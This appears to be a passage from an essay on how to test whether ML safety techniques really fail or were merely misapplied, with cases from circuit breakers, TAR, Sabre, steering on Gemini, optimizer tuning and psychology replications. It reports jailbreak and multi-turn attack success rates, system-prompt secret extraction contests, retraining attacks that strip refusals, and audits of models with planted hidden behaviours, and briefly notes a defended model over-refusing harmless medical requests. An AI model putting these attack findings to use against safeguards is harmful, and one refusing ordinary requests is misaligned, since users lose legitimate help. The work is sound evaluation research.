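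| Version | What the developers said about it | CIFAR-10 accuracy under Carlini's attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | The code behind the paper | 0% |
| Second | It restores a component that the paper left out as unimportant | 0%, on a model Carlini trained |
| Third | It corrects the second and comes with an official model | 0% |
| Fourth | It drops that component and matches the original experiments | 4% |

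The second row shows how an outsider's reimplementation can leave room for dispute. The developers hadn't been able to supply a trained model, so Carlini trained one with their code. They objected that the fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10. The objection was legitimate until they released their own model, which he broke the same day.

TAR's developers had changed only the data, but Sabre's developers added a component that their paper never mentioned and called it part of the original design. They later removed it and said that the version without it matched the original experiments. Carlini points out that the original experiments can't have both included and omitted the component. Much of this history rests on his account of private correspondence, but he prints in full the developers' reply to his first criticisms.

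In that reply they used two of the defences open to them. First, they said that attacks which don't use gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone able to compute gradients can also ignore them, so a threat model that includes attackers with gradients also includes attackers without them. Second, they said that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant picking the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. According to Carlini, they also said in correspondence that Sabre was meant to resist only the attacks in the paper. That claim is so narrow that his results don't contradict it, but the paper had described Sabre as "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks".

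### Raising the attacker's costs

A defence can be worth having even if somebody can break it. This is a better argument for defenders than any that Sabre's developers used, and the dispute over circuit breakers is a good test of it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed this activation-scrambling method, which O'Brien and colleagues later tried for unlearning, as a defence against jailbreaks. The paper called the method "attack-agnostic" because it targets the harmful answer and not any particular way of asking for it. A Llama model with ordinary refusal training complied with harmful requests 38.1% of the time on average, across nine kinds of attack and a condition with no attack. With circuit breakers, the average was 3.8%.

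Zou and colleagues reported some successful attacks and never claimed that their defence would stop them all. One jailbreak therefore doesn't refute them, but an attacker with a much higher success rate than they reported would. As with TAR, the average obscures how well the strongest attack did. On a second model, Mistral, the average success rate was 9.8%, but the best attack reached 23.3%.

Their threat model is less clear. Some of their tests let the attacker alter numbers inside the model, which chatbot users can't do. They present these tests as stand-ins for worst-case attackers, yet also describe one of them as "an unrealistically strong threat model". A critic who beats the defence by altering those numbers has refuted the result for that test, but hasn't shown that people who can only type can beat it.

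Attackers who can only type prompts have beaten circuit breakers in other tests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated attempts succeeded against the circuit-breaker model when the attacker could spread a request over several turns of conversation. Zou and colleagues' 3.8% comes from single-turn attacks, but an "attack-agnostic" defence ought to cover conversations too. The 54.2% is less certain than it looks, because a language model scored the attempts and the study used only ten harmful goals. Nasr and colleagues, who warn that automatic scorers can be unreliable, checked their own successes by hand and report succeeding on every request they tried against circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had less contrary evidence to answer when they published their paper at a conference in late 2024, and in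 that version they kept the same results and the word "attack-agnostic".

Other evidence favours the defence. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) added circuit breakers to a different Llama model, using training scripts from the defence's developers, and attacked it with its own automated method. The attack failed on all of the first 100 requests and succeeded on only 10 of 520 in a larger set. If the defence had done badly, its developers could have objected that outsiders had built it on a model it wasn't tuned for. Nobody had a reason to raise that objection because the defence did well.

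In the discussion under *breaking circuit breakers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, critics and sympathisers disagreed about which of these results matter. One critic argued that a single case is informative because robustness is a worst-case claim. Another participant objected that the post tested its attack on the same request used to tune it. This participant was interested in how much extra work the defence creates for attackers, and would have considered a fourfold increase in the attempts needed per success a very strong result against that type of attack. The participant also warned that people often believe they have jailbroken a model when it still can't or won't supply the detailed knowledge that would make an answer dangerous.

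Suppose each jailbreak attempt works 40% of the time on an ordinary model and 2% of the time on a defended one. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 2.5 attempts on the ordinary model and 50 on the defended one. That may be enough to stop a casual attacker who types each attempt by hand, but it would barely slow down one who uses a script. Nasr and colleagues similarly grant that detectors, which did badly in their tests, can be useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

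The claim that a defence makes attacks take more effort is also a claim about every attacker in the threat model, since attackers will use the easiest method that works. A critic can refute it with one easy attack. The multi-turn study comes close, because attempts succeeded only slightly more often on the original Llama model than on the one defended with circuit breakers, so the defence added very little effort for that attacker.

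Defences can harm honest users too. The critic on LessWrong pointed out that the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more. The circuit-breaker model refused to help someone who said they had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It refused unusually often on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, though not on a sample of ordinary chats. The same critic still called circuit breakers a major step forward. The company could make its fraud probe almost unbeatable by flagging every message that mentions money, so a defender who claims to have made attacks harder should report refusals of harmless requests alongside the attack results.

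## What one team can do alone: controls, fair tuning and several implementations

In most of these disputes, critics had to run new experiments after publishing to answer the objection that they had implemented the technique wrongly. Critics who expect this objection can do much of that work before publishing, without help from the technique's proponents. They can show that they got the technique to work in at least one case, and that they searched for good settings as hard as a proponent would have.

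### From the original success to the new failure

A good place to start is a test that the technique has already passed, such as the company's own successful trial of the fraud probe. If the outside team reruns that trial and gets the same score, the company can hardly say that the team doesn't know how to run a probe. The team can then change one thing, such as the model. If the probe stops working, the new model is the most likely reason.

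*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with DoLa, a method for making models more truthful. DoLa compares the model's predictions at an earlier layer and at its last layer, and favours words whose probability rose between the two. Its inventors had reported results only for Llama 1, an early family of open models. *Steering off Course* began with a Llama 1 model and found a fault in the original scoring, which added up raw scores as if they were log-probabilities. This can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true answers to popular misconceptions, DoLa had seemed to raise the share of probability on true answers from 0.41 to 0.64. Correct scoring reduced the 0.64 to 0.52, which is still a substantial gain.

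They then ran the corrected version on nine other models. On questions with a single true answer, DoLa had raised Llama 1's accuracy from 26% to 32%. It raised Pythia's from 23% to 26%, but accuracy in the other eight models stayed the same or fell, even with the best settings the researchers found for each. A bug is unlikely to explain these failures, because the same procedure had improved Llama 1's accuracy. The researchers suggest that DoLa fails because the probabilities of true and false answers tend to jump at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an early one does little to show which answer is true.

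Changing one thing at a time can also show which of several differences matters. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, compared optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training, by how quickly they brought nine networks to a target. An optimizer that was fastest on all nine would score 1. Two versions of an optimizer called Muon got quite different scores, so the researchers turned one into the other step by step:

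| Software | Muon's extra calculation | Settings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | repeated on every GPU | JAX version's | 0.285 |
| PyTorch | repeated on every GPU | JAX version's | 0.297 |
| PyTorch | divided between GPUs | JAX version's | 0.314 |
| PyTorch | divided between GPUs | PyTorch version's | 0.423 |
| PyTorch | repeated on every GPU | PyTorch version's | 0.383 |

The new settings account for 0.109 of the total gain of 0.139, or 79%. But the order of the steps matters, as the last row shows. Dividing the calculation between GPUs added 0.017 with the first settings and 0.040 with the second, probably because extra speed helps more when the settings are good enough to reach the target in time. A critic who tried that change only with the first settings would have underestimated its benefit by more than half.

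A tester should also check that the technique is switched on. The runner-up in the same contest was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a long memory of past gradients to AdamW, the standard optimizer. This entry phased the memory in over 500,000 steps, but the training runs lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the memory came twelfth out of 13. A proponent who hadn't read the settings could have cited the second place as a win for AdEMAMix.

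### Known cases, natural and planted

Sometimes there is no earlier success to reproduce, for example if no one has ever detected a secretly deceptive model. The tester can still run a positive control. Alignment researchers have an advantage here over the physicists who calibrated gravitational-wave detectors, because they can often plant the property they are looking for.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used such a control to defend a negative result about whether models can report on their own workings. Ferrara altered the computations of eight open models while they ran, for instance by changing their activations, and asked each model whether anything had changed. Matched sham runs left the computations unaltered. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models' answers separated the real changes from the shams with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

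To address the objection that the test was too blunt to pick up a correct report, Ferrara also ran it on a model specially trained to report such changes. This model was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with alterations it had not met in training. A linear probe also detected the changes from the activations of two of the ordinary models, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, so there was something to report. An equivalence test put an upper limit of 0.15 percentage points of AUC on any advantage the ordinary models had over guessing. That is more informative than a bare failure to find an effect, which leaves open how large an effect the test could have missed.

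This control still leaves some room for objection, because it shows that the test detects a strong, trained report but the test might miss a weak one. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated less confidence in that answer after a real change, and the stated confidence alone gave an AUC of 0.647. Someone who objected that Ferrara had scored the wrong output would be partly right about that model, so the paper limits its negative result to the yes-or-no reports.

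A positive control is most useful when it fails. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a test of whether a given direction in a model's activations lies within a three-dimensional space of moral concepts. Directions that came from moral texts should have passed easily. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. The activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and in so small a space even a random direction overlaps a good deal with any three of them:

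$$\sqrt{3/14.7} \approx 0.45$$

A low score for the model's refusal direction would therefore have been uninformative there. Without the control, it could easily have been mistaken for evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

The control can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a method at four places in two small models by removing directions that should have damaged the prediction of a particular concept. The method detected these directions 100%, 79%, 55% and 7% of the time. Where the rate was 7%, removing the direction usually did less damage to the target concept than to everything else, so the low rate is weak evidence against the method. The researchers used the control only at the two places where it had worked as intended. They were right to do so, but they judged the control with the same score they used for detection, so the two high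 rates are not fully independent evidence.

For auditing tools, the known case is usually a model with a planted behaviour. Before judging any tool, Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their 56 models showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. SAEs then gave the auditing agent little benefit on any type of model, and critics could not object that there was nothing to find. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

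But planted behaviours vary in how easy they are to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. The success of four auditing tools still varied widely between versions. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often harder to find, and quirks learned by imitating another model were usually much harder.

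When a planted behaviour is easy to find, a tool's failure is more informative than its success. A tool that misses an easy plant will probably miss harder ones, but finding it shows only that the tool runs, and a proponent can still object that the tool was set up too crudely for a behaviour that arose naturally. Testers can reduce the problem by planting the same behaviour in several ways and reporting how visible each version is. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the more often a model put its planted bias into words, the more often an auditor found the bias through conversation alone (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) controls for this by comparing every tool that looks inside a model with a method that sees only the same ten questions and answers. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every internal tool, so finding the planted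 rule in those models was no evidence that an internal tool had added anything.

### The arithmetic of a failed search

"You used the wrong settings" is hard to refute completely, but a tester can say how likely it is. Suppose that a share $p$ of the settings in some range would make the technique work, and the tester tries $n$ of them at random. The chance of missing every working one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

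If 5% of the settings work, 20 random trials miss them all 36% of the time. It takes 59 trials to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if only 1% of the settings work. A proponent can therefore reasonably reply that 20 failed trials were too few, but has very little basis for saying so after 300.

This calculation assumes that the test detects a good setting the first time it is tried. If a noisy test detects a good setting only half the time, the 5% effectively becomes 2.5%, and the critic needs 119 trials instead of 59. Any setting that seems to work must then be confirmed on fresh examples, as a rescue would be.

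Above all, the calculation covers only the range the tester searched. If the fraud probe works only at layer 20 and the team tries a thousand combinations of settings at layers 1 to 10, $p$ is zero, and the thousand failures don't show whether the probe works at layer 20. If the best setting found is at the edge of the range, better ones may lie beyond it.

Da Silva and colleagues' tests of *function vectors* show how much the range of settings tried can matter. To make a function vector, a researcher gives a model examples of a task, such as naming the capitals of countries, and averages the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between tokens. Adding the result to the activations should make the model do the task without examples. With the inventors' default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached at least 90% of the accuracy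 that the model gets from five examples. That figure rose to 52% when the researchers tried up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64, at every layer. For one Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals didn't work at all with fewer than 128 heads, whereas the default for a model of that size was 2 or 16.

Testing only the default settings would have made function vectors look much worse than they are. The wider search took more work, but it made the remaining failures more convincing. The researchers counted the best score from the whole search, which if anything favours the technique, and nearly half of the combinations still fell short.

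### Tuning the baseline as well

Critics have to properly tune the technique they expect to fail, and proponents have to do the same for the baseline they expect to beat. Machine learning researchers have a long record of getting this wrong. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested newer designs for language models against the LSTM, a design from 1997. In earlier papers, one of the newer designs, the recurrent highway network, had scored 65.4 on a standard test where lower is better, and an LSTM of similar size had scored 69.0. After automatic tuning, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the models, the LSTM scored 58.3 and the recurrent highway network 62.2. Both had improved, but the LSTM far more. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the inventors of the newer design had already tuned it more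 thoroughly, which is almost unavoidable when people develop a method.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested a family of image generators, giving each model 100 random settings. Most of the models reached similar scores, and a model with a poor reputation and a large tuning budget could beat a good one with a small budget. They concluded that reporting only the best score is meaningless, and that researchers should report the distribution of scores for a given budget.

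Researchers still undertune their baselines. Recent papers have claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. None of the rivals was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Several of the earlier papers had used the same AdamW recipe for small models, and tuning only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Giving every method identical settings is also unfair, because the best settings can differ. Lion, one of the rivals, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

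Two teams can both tune carefully and still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports extensive tuning, but it ranks the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than Mars. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, which the two teams chose to suit different hardware. Both teams published their code and settings, so anyone with enough computing power can test this explanation.

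Publishing the whole search has another benefit, which is that readers can work out who would have won with a smaller budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, provide the formula. If $\hat P(V \le v)$ is the share of random trials that scored $v$ or less, the expected best score from $n$ trials is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\Big(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\Big)$$

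The part in brackets is the chance that the best of the $n$ trials scores exactly $v$. Suppose the team tries ten random settings for the fraud probe. Nine of them catch 40 requests and one catches 80, while the keyword filter catches 60 however anyone sets it. The probe's expected best is then

$$40 \times 0.9^n + 80 \times (1 - 0.9^n)$$

This is 44 for one trial, 58.7 for six and 60.9 for seven. The filter is the better choice for customers who can run up to six trials, and the probe is better for those who can run more. The company and the critics could therefore both be right, for different customers. In a real case, Dodge and colleagues found that simple logistic regression was better than a neural network at judging the sentiment of sentences when each had fewer than ten trials, and worse when each had more.

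The formula holds only for settings chosen at random, and it can't predict what more trials would have found. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that it is also biased towards answers that are too low. In the example it gives 66 for ten trials, although the ten trials found a setting that catches 80. Kasimbeg and colleagues avoid this problem by never drawing the same trial twice.

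Their results also show why an equal number of trials may not satisfy a proponent. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of four optimizers. DiLoCo, which has four settings to tune, failed in 1% of trials, and AdEMAMix, which has seven, failed in 85%. Three random trials would all fail about 61% of the time for AdEMAMix and almost never for DiLoCo. DiLoCo had the best expected result with up to five trials, but Muon and NAdamW overtook it as the budget grew. A proponent of AdEMAMix could fairly object that a small equal budget measures how easy a method is to tune more than how good it can be. Lucic and colleagues considered such a comparison fair because users have to do the same search. That justifies it for claims about ordinary use, but not for claims about the technique's best performance. Readers can judge both kinds of claim if they see the full curve of expected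 results against the number of trials.

### More models and shared code

"You tested the wrong model" is easier to answer if a team can afford the computing to test many models. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Even after the full search, only 76% of the combinations of model and task reached half of the accuracy that five examples give. A related method, task vectors, reached that level in 69%. Proponents cannot blame such results on one odd model. Size seems to matter for task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. But the researchers found no architectural feature, such as the number of layers or attention heads, that explained the failures, so in most cases a user with a new model still has to try the technique on it. Testing many models also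 does not refute a claim about only some of them. For example, DoLa does help Llama 1, which is all that its inventors had measured.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways, mostly by retraining them, to see whether they would go on refusing harmful requests. It tuned each attack separately for each model, with a search program that ran 40 trials and used the early results to choose later settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests.

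Five of the models had special defences, including TAR and circuit breakers. The researchers used weights released by the defences' own developers, so the developers couldn't object that somebody else had trained their defence badly. They could still object to the threat model, because Zou and colleagues had proposed circuit breakers against jailbreaks, and an attacker who retrains the model goes beyond that. The results also depend on how much ability a model is allowed to lose in an attack. When the researchers relaxed the limit from the standard 10% to 20%, some models looked considerably more harmful. With no limit, some of the attacks counted as successful left models too damaged to be much use to a criminal.

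Large comparisons like these usually run everything through one set of code, which makes the results comparable but lets one bug affect all of them. A second implementation helps only if its authors don't copy the first. Schedule-Free AdamW, an optimizer in the contest run by Kasimbeg and colleagues, had early versions in PyTorch and JAX that lacked the same correction. Both collected certain running averages with one set of weights and used them with another, which stalled training on a standard image task. Two such failures would have looked like strong evidence against the method. Correcting the fault made training stable, although the optimizer still didn't reach the target in time.

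Standard settings can also suit one method better than another. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) built five steering methods from shared parts and tested them on three models with 17 datasets. It searched only the layers between about a quarter and four fifths of the way through each model, citing earlier work that found the middle layers best. That work is also the main source of one of the five methods, difference-in-means (DIM). When the aim was to make models answer harmful requests, DIM had 6.50 units of wanted effect per unit of side effect on a Llama model and 4.48 on a Qwen model, compared with 0.87 and 0.16 for contrastive activation addition (CAA). The range may well suit both methods, and the gap is probably too large for the choice of layers to explain. But proponents of CAA could reasonably ask for a search of the remaining layers, especially since Da Silva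 and colleagues found that the best layer for function vectors varied widely between models and tasks.

Siu and colleagues also say they made "reasonable decisions" where the published descriptions didn't make clear how a method should fit into their framework. For one method, they followed the original paper where AxBench had not, so the two benchmarks now report scores for different procedures under the same name. Testing more models or running more trials can't settle which version is correct, but the method's inventors may be able to.

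## Implementations run by the method's own proponents

Letting inventors apply their own method is the most direct way to learn how they want it applied. The outside team could give the company 500 labelled requests, let it train and tune the fraud probe as it likes, and then score the finished probe on 100 requests the company has never seen. If the probe still catches 40 and the filter 60, the company can't blame anyone else's choice of layer. The bank also learns more from this result, because it can be much surer that the probe was implemented adequately.

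In this design, the method's proponents build or approve the implementation, while someone else controls the test data and the scoring. How far the result settles the dispute depends on how involved the proponents are.

| What the proponents do | What they can no longer say after a failure | What they can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | "You misread our instructions", on any point the testers raised | "You never asked about the setting that mattered" |
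| Supply code or a checkpoint | "You built it wrong" | "You tuned it badly" |
| Tune the method themselves | "You applied it wrong" | "You gave it the wrong task" |
| Run the whole study | "You gave it the wrong task" | "It needs more work" |

Answers and code weaken only the objection's first premise, that the testers departed from the correct application. If the proponents do the tuning, that premise is false, so a departure can't have caused the failure. It also becomes harder to believe that a correct application exists, because the people most likely to find it have looked and failed. Proponents who run the whole study also choose the claim it tests, so they can't object that it tested something else.

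An implementation run by a method's proponents doesn't show that ordinary users could apply it. This matters a good deal if the implementation succeeds, but hardly at all if it fails. A failure by proponents is therefore more convincing than a failure by outsiders, but a success by proponents is less convincing than a success by outsiders, especially if the proponents also scored the results.

### The Gemini steering project

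Alex Turner helped start research on steering language models. At Google DeepMind, he and Mark Kurzeja tried to make steering useful for Gemini and published a result that Turner called "largely negative".

An older way of making steering vectors had worked on Gemini 1.0 but seemed not to carry over to Gemini 1.5. They switched to a newer one, BiDPO, which learns the vector by training. Adding the vector should make the right answer to a question more likely than the wrong one, and subtracting it should do the opposite. They trained on 256 questions from TruthfulQA and tuned the settings thoroughly. They also gave the same 256 questions to two rivals, a prompt containing all of them as worked examples, and LoRA fine-tuning. Turner and Kurzeja's full write-up gives results for two successive versions of Gemini 1.5, both of which scored about 75% without help:

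| Method | Gain on the first version (percentage points) | Gain on the second version (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 16 | 17.6 |
| Examples in the prompt | 4 | 20 |
| LoRA | 17.8 | at least 20 |

Steering helped about as much on the second version of the model as on the first, but prompting improved so much that it outperformed steering. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version had been unusually poor at learning from examples in its prompt, so their early success was due in large part to a weak baseline. An outside critic who had tested only the second version would probably have been told it was the wrong model, and could not easily have answered that objection.

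Other promising results also disappeared. Training on a single question had raised accuracy by more than ten points on the first version, but it produced no significant gain on the second. A Google team that had strongly preferred steered outputs to prompted ones now strongly preferred the prompted ones. When the model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, steering made them slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which were steered.

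One of the early successes was the result of a labelling error. Steering seemed to raise accuracy from 25% to 56% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, but the labels were reversed. If each question had two options, accuracy had actually fallen from 75% to 44%. The apparent starting score of 25% would also have been far below the 50% expected from guessing, a warning sign the researchers may have missed because they were pleased with the rise. In their post-mortem, they recommend inspecting every dataset by hand and note that their 256 validation questions were too few to detect gains much smaller than ten points.

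Turner publicly credited Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic who had predicted the outcome better. In a comment, Turner wrote that when the bad results arrived, he "could feel the cope rising." The most painful part was losing a bet. Turner made himself say aloud that he had been wrong to be excited and that Greenblatt had been more right, and he found everything easier after that.

The project is hard to dismiss as evidence against this use of steering because steering's proponents picked the model, method, settings and task. They still doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, but that doubt counts equally against their earlier successes. They also remain hopeful about a different technique, which steers a model only under certain conditions. The weakness of relying on such projects is that the proponents decide whether to publish the results. Turner and Kurzeja published theirs, as Smith and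 colleagues did with their SAE results, but a team that stopped after the first version of Gemini 1.5 could have honestly reported a success.

### Does the proponents' help change the result?

If outsiders often fail because they lack a detail the inventors could supply, asking the inventors should noticeably raise their success rate. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers. Raff wrote his own code without looking at the authors' code, and counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. He reproduced 162 papers, or 64%. He emailed questions about 50 of the papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply but only 1 of the other 24.

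Authors' replies probably helped Raff reproduce papers, but his figures don't show how much. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers and keep better records, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have made him try harder. He also did all the reproductions himself. The papers he asked about seem to have been harder to reproduce than the rest, since he succeeded with 46% of them and 68% of the others. When he failed, he rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. He more often blamed a missing step or a "minor" setting that made a big difference, which is also how people who make the "you applied it wrong" objection explain failed tests.

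An experiment could separate the effect of help from the kind of author who gives it. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff describe one from psychology in *Many Labs 4*. A 1994 study had found that Americans who thought about their own death became more favourable to a writer who praised the United States. The project recruited 21 American laboratories and randomly assigned about half to follow a procedure based on the original article, with changes and informal tips from several of its authors. The others had to design their own version without consulting experts.

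Neither group found the effect. The overall estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Klein and colleagues call this "the worst possible outcome" for their purpose, because expert advice can't enlarge an effect that isn't there, and they refer readers to Many Labs 5, a related project. Still, because the advised laboratories also failed to reproduce the 1994 finding, a lack of expertise can't easily explain the unadvised laboratories' failure, unless the advice left out what the experts knew.

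In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate claims from 164 papers, using the original materials where they could get them, and about half held up. A study of expert help that relies on a single finding could therefore easily choose one that does not replicate.

Tom Pyszczynski, who co-wrote the 1994 study, and two colleagues still objected in 2020 to how the Many Labs 4 team had analysed its data. They read the team's registered plan as requiring at least 40 participants per condition in each laboratory, and said the team had departed from it. When they kept only the laboratories that met this minimum, they found a significant effect.

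In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalysed the data under each side's rules and their own. They calculated Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more likely the data are if there is no effect than if there is an effect of the same size everywhere. A value below 1 favours the effect. Each row covers three rules about which participants to include.

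| Whose rules | Laboratories | Participants | Bayes factor against the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 17 | 1,070 to 1,544 | 4.2 to 5.4 |
| Pyszczynski and colleagues | 7 | 225 to 699 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues | 9 to 21 | 272 to 2,211 | 2.8 to 14.0 |

The objectors' rules leave so few people that the data hardly favour either side. Their objection therefore makes the negative result inconclusive, but it doesn't show that the effect is real. Hoogeveen and colleagues also analysed all 45 distinct datasets that the various rules could produce, and most of the results counted against the effect.

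*Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies* (Lakens, 2022) describes other replications in which the original authors had more say. They helped design the study and approved the final version as the best available test. One project tested the claim that people respond faster when the movement they have to make matches the direction described in a sentence. The original authors agreed beforehand that a difference under 50 milliseconds would be negligible. The replication had almost 1,300 participants, compared with 44 to 72 in each original experiment, and the typical difference was close to zero. Lakens, who took part in that project, argues that authors who have approved a test can't afterwards blame its failure on details of the procedure.

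### Each side looks after its own method

In psychotherapy, researchers' results correlate with their *allegiance*, the field's term for a belief that one therapy is better. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* combined 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials and compared trials whose researchers had an allegiance with the rest. Odds ratios in favour of the preferred therapy were 1.31 times as large when researchers had an allegiance (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66). If neutral researchers found that a therapy doubled the odds of recovery, its supporters would typically find that it multiplied them by about 2.6. The pattern appeared for every type of therapy except cognitive behavioural therapy.

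This doesn't prove that allegiance distorts results. Supporters may deliver their therapy better, which is roughly the implementation objection, or they may have come to support it because it worked for them. The trials can also favour one therapy by testing a weak version of the other, which alignment researchers would recognise as an untuned baseline. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* compares humanistic therapies with others. Many of the researchers in the trials it covers favoured the other therapy, and many of the humanistic treatments were not serious attempts at treatment.

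This review describes one remedy, in which the proponents of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial. In the fraud test, the filter's owner would get the same 500 requests and the same amount of time as the company.

### Contests in which defenders enter their own systems

Security researchers have run competitions with this arrangement. In the one described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024), teams tried to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret in its instructions. A defence could consist of further instructions, a filter written in code and a filter run by a language model. Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted the 44 that left the chatbot useful for other purposes. Attackers could practise freely on each defence before the scored round.

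Attackers got past all 44 defences at least once. The defenders had built these themselves, so none could blame a failure on someone else's implementation. But attackers extracted a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 recorded chats, so the contest refutes claims of perfect secrecy more clearly than it refutes claims that a defence makes attacks harder.

Amazon ran a contest in 2025 between ten university teams. As Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, five teams built safe coding assistants on a model that Amazon supplied, and five built automated attackers. In each tournament every attacker had 200 conversations with every assistant. The attackers tried to get insecure code or help with a cyberattack, and Amazon scored the conversations with a code analyser and panels of human experts. To stop defenders from winning by refusing everything, Amazon also tested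 usefulness on examples that the teams hadn't seen, and calculated

$$\text{score} = \text{share of attacks resisted} \times \left(\frac{\text{usefulness}}{100}\right)^4$$

where usefulness is a percentage of the original model's. In the first tournament, one assistant resisted 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of its usefulness, which reduced its score to 27.1. It finished behind an assistant that resisted just 50.3% and lost no usefulness.

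A defender in this contest can't blame the implementation, but its result still depends on who attacks. These are the figures from the third tournament:

| Rank of assistant | Average success of the five attackers | Success of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 44.5% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 83.5% |

The same team was the best attacker in every row. If it had not taken part, the assistant in second place would have given way in only 5% of conversations and looked almost secure. The third assistant was the safest of the five when each was judged by its strongest attacker.

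The rankings also changed a lot between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues think this happened because defenders trained on the attacks that had just beaten them, so a successful attacker could expect to do worse next time. They recommend holding tournaments more often and averaging the results of several. A losing team could also blame the rules, which limited the combined size of any helper models to 800 million parameters and required an answer within 45 seconds. That would fairly defend the team's method in general, but not its performance under those limits. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* kept the adversarial format for a second challenge, which ran in 2026.

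Large developers have also let outsiders test their models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. For a month, volunteers attacked AI agents built on 22 models, some of them unreleased, without knowing which model each agent used. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after attackers had had weeks of practice, so it may have looked more vulnerable than it was.

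Defenders in these contests face live opponents, but organisers can also supply the test cases themselves. In the Anti-BAD Challenge, a competition at the 2026 SaTML conference, entrants bring methods for removing backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and the organisers provide the models. A similar contest could work for probes or steering. *ACEA* (2026) offers a permanent platform where one team's attacker can face another team's defender, and argues that no shared venue for this existed before. The Amazon tournaments had already provided one, though only for teams that Amazon selected.

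### Proponents who decline, over-tune or disown

Proponents may not want to take part. Raff's questions went unanswered for nearly half of the papers. One author of the 1994 study told the Many Labs 4 team beforehand that he or she would not run it between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when Americans' feelings about their country might be unusual. An objection made before the results deserves more weight than one made afterward. If proponents don't answer, testers can publish the invitation and use the inventors' released code. Silence makes a later complaint about the settings less persuasive, though it doesn't show that the method fails.

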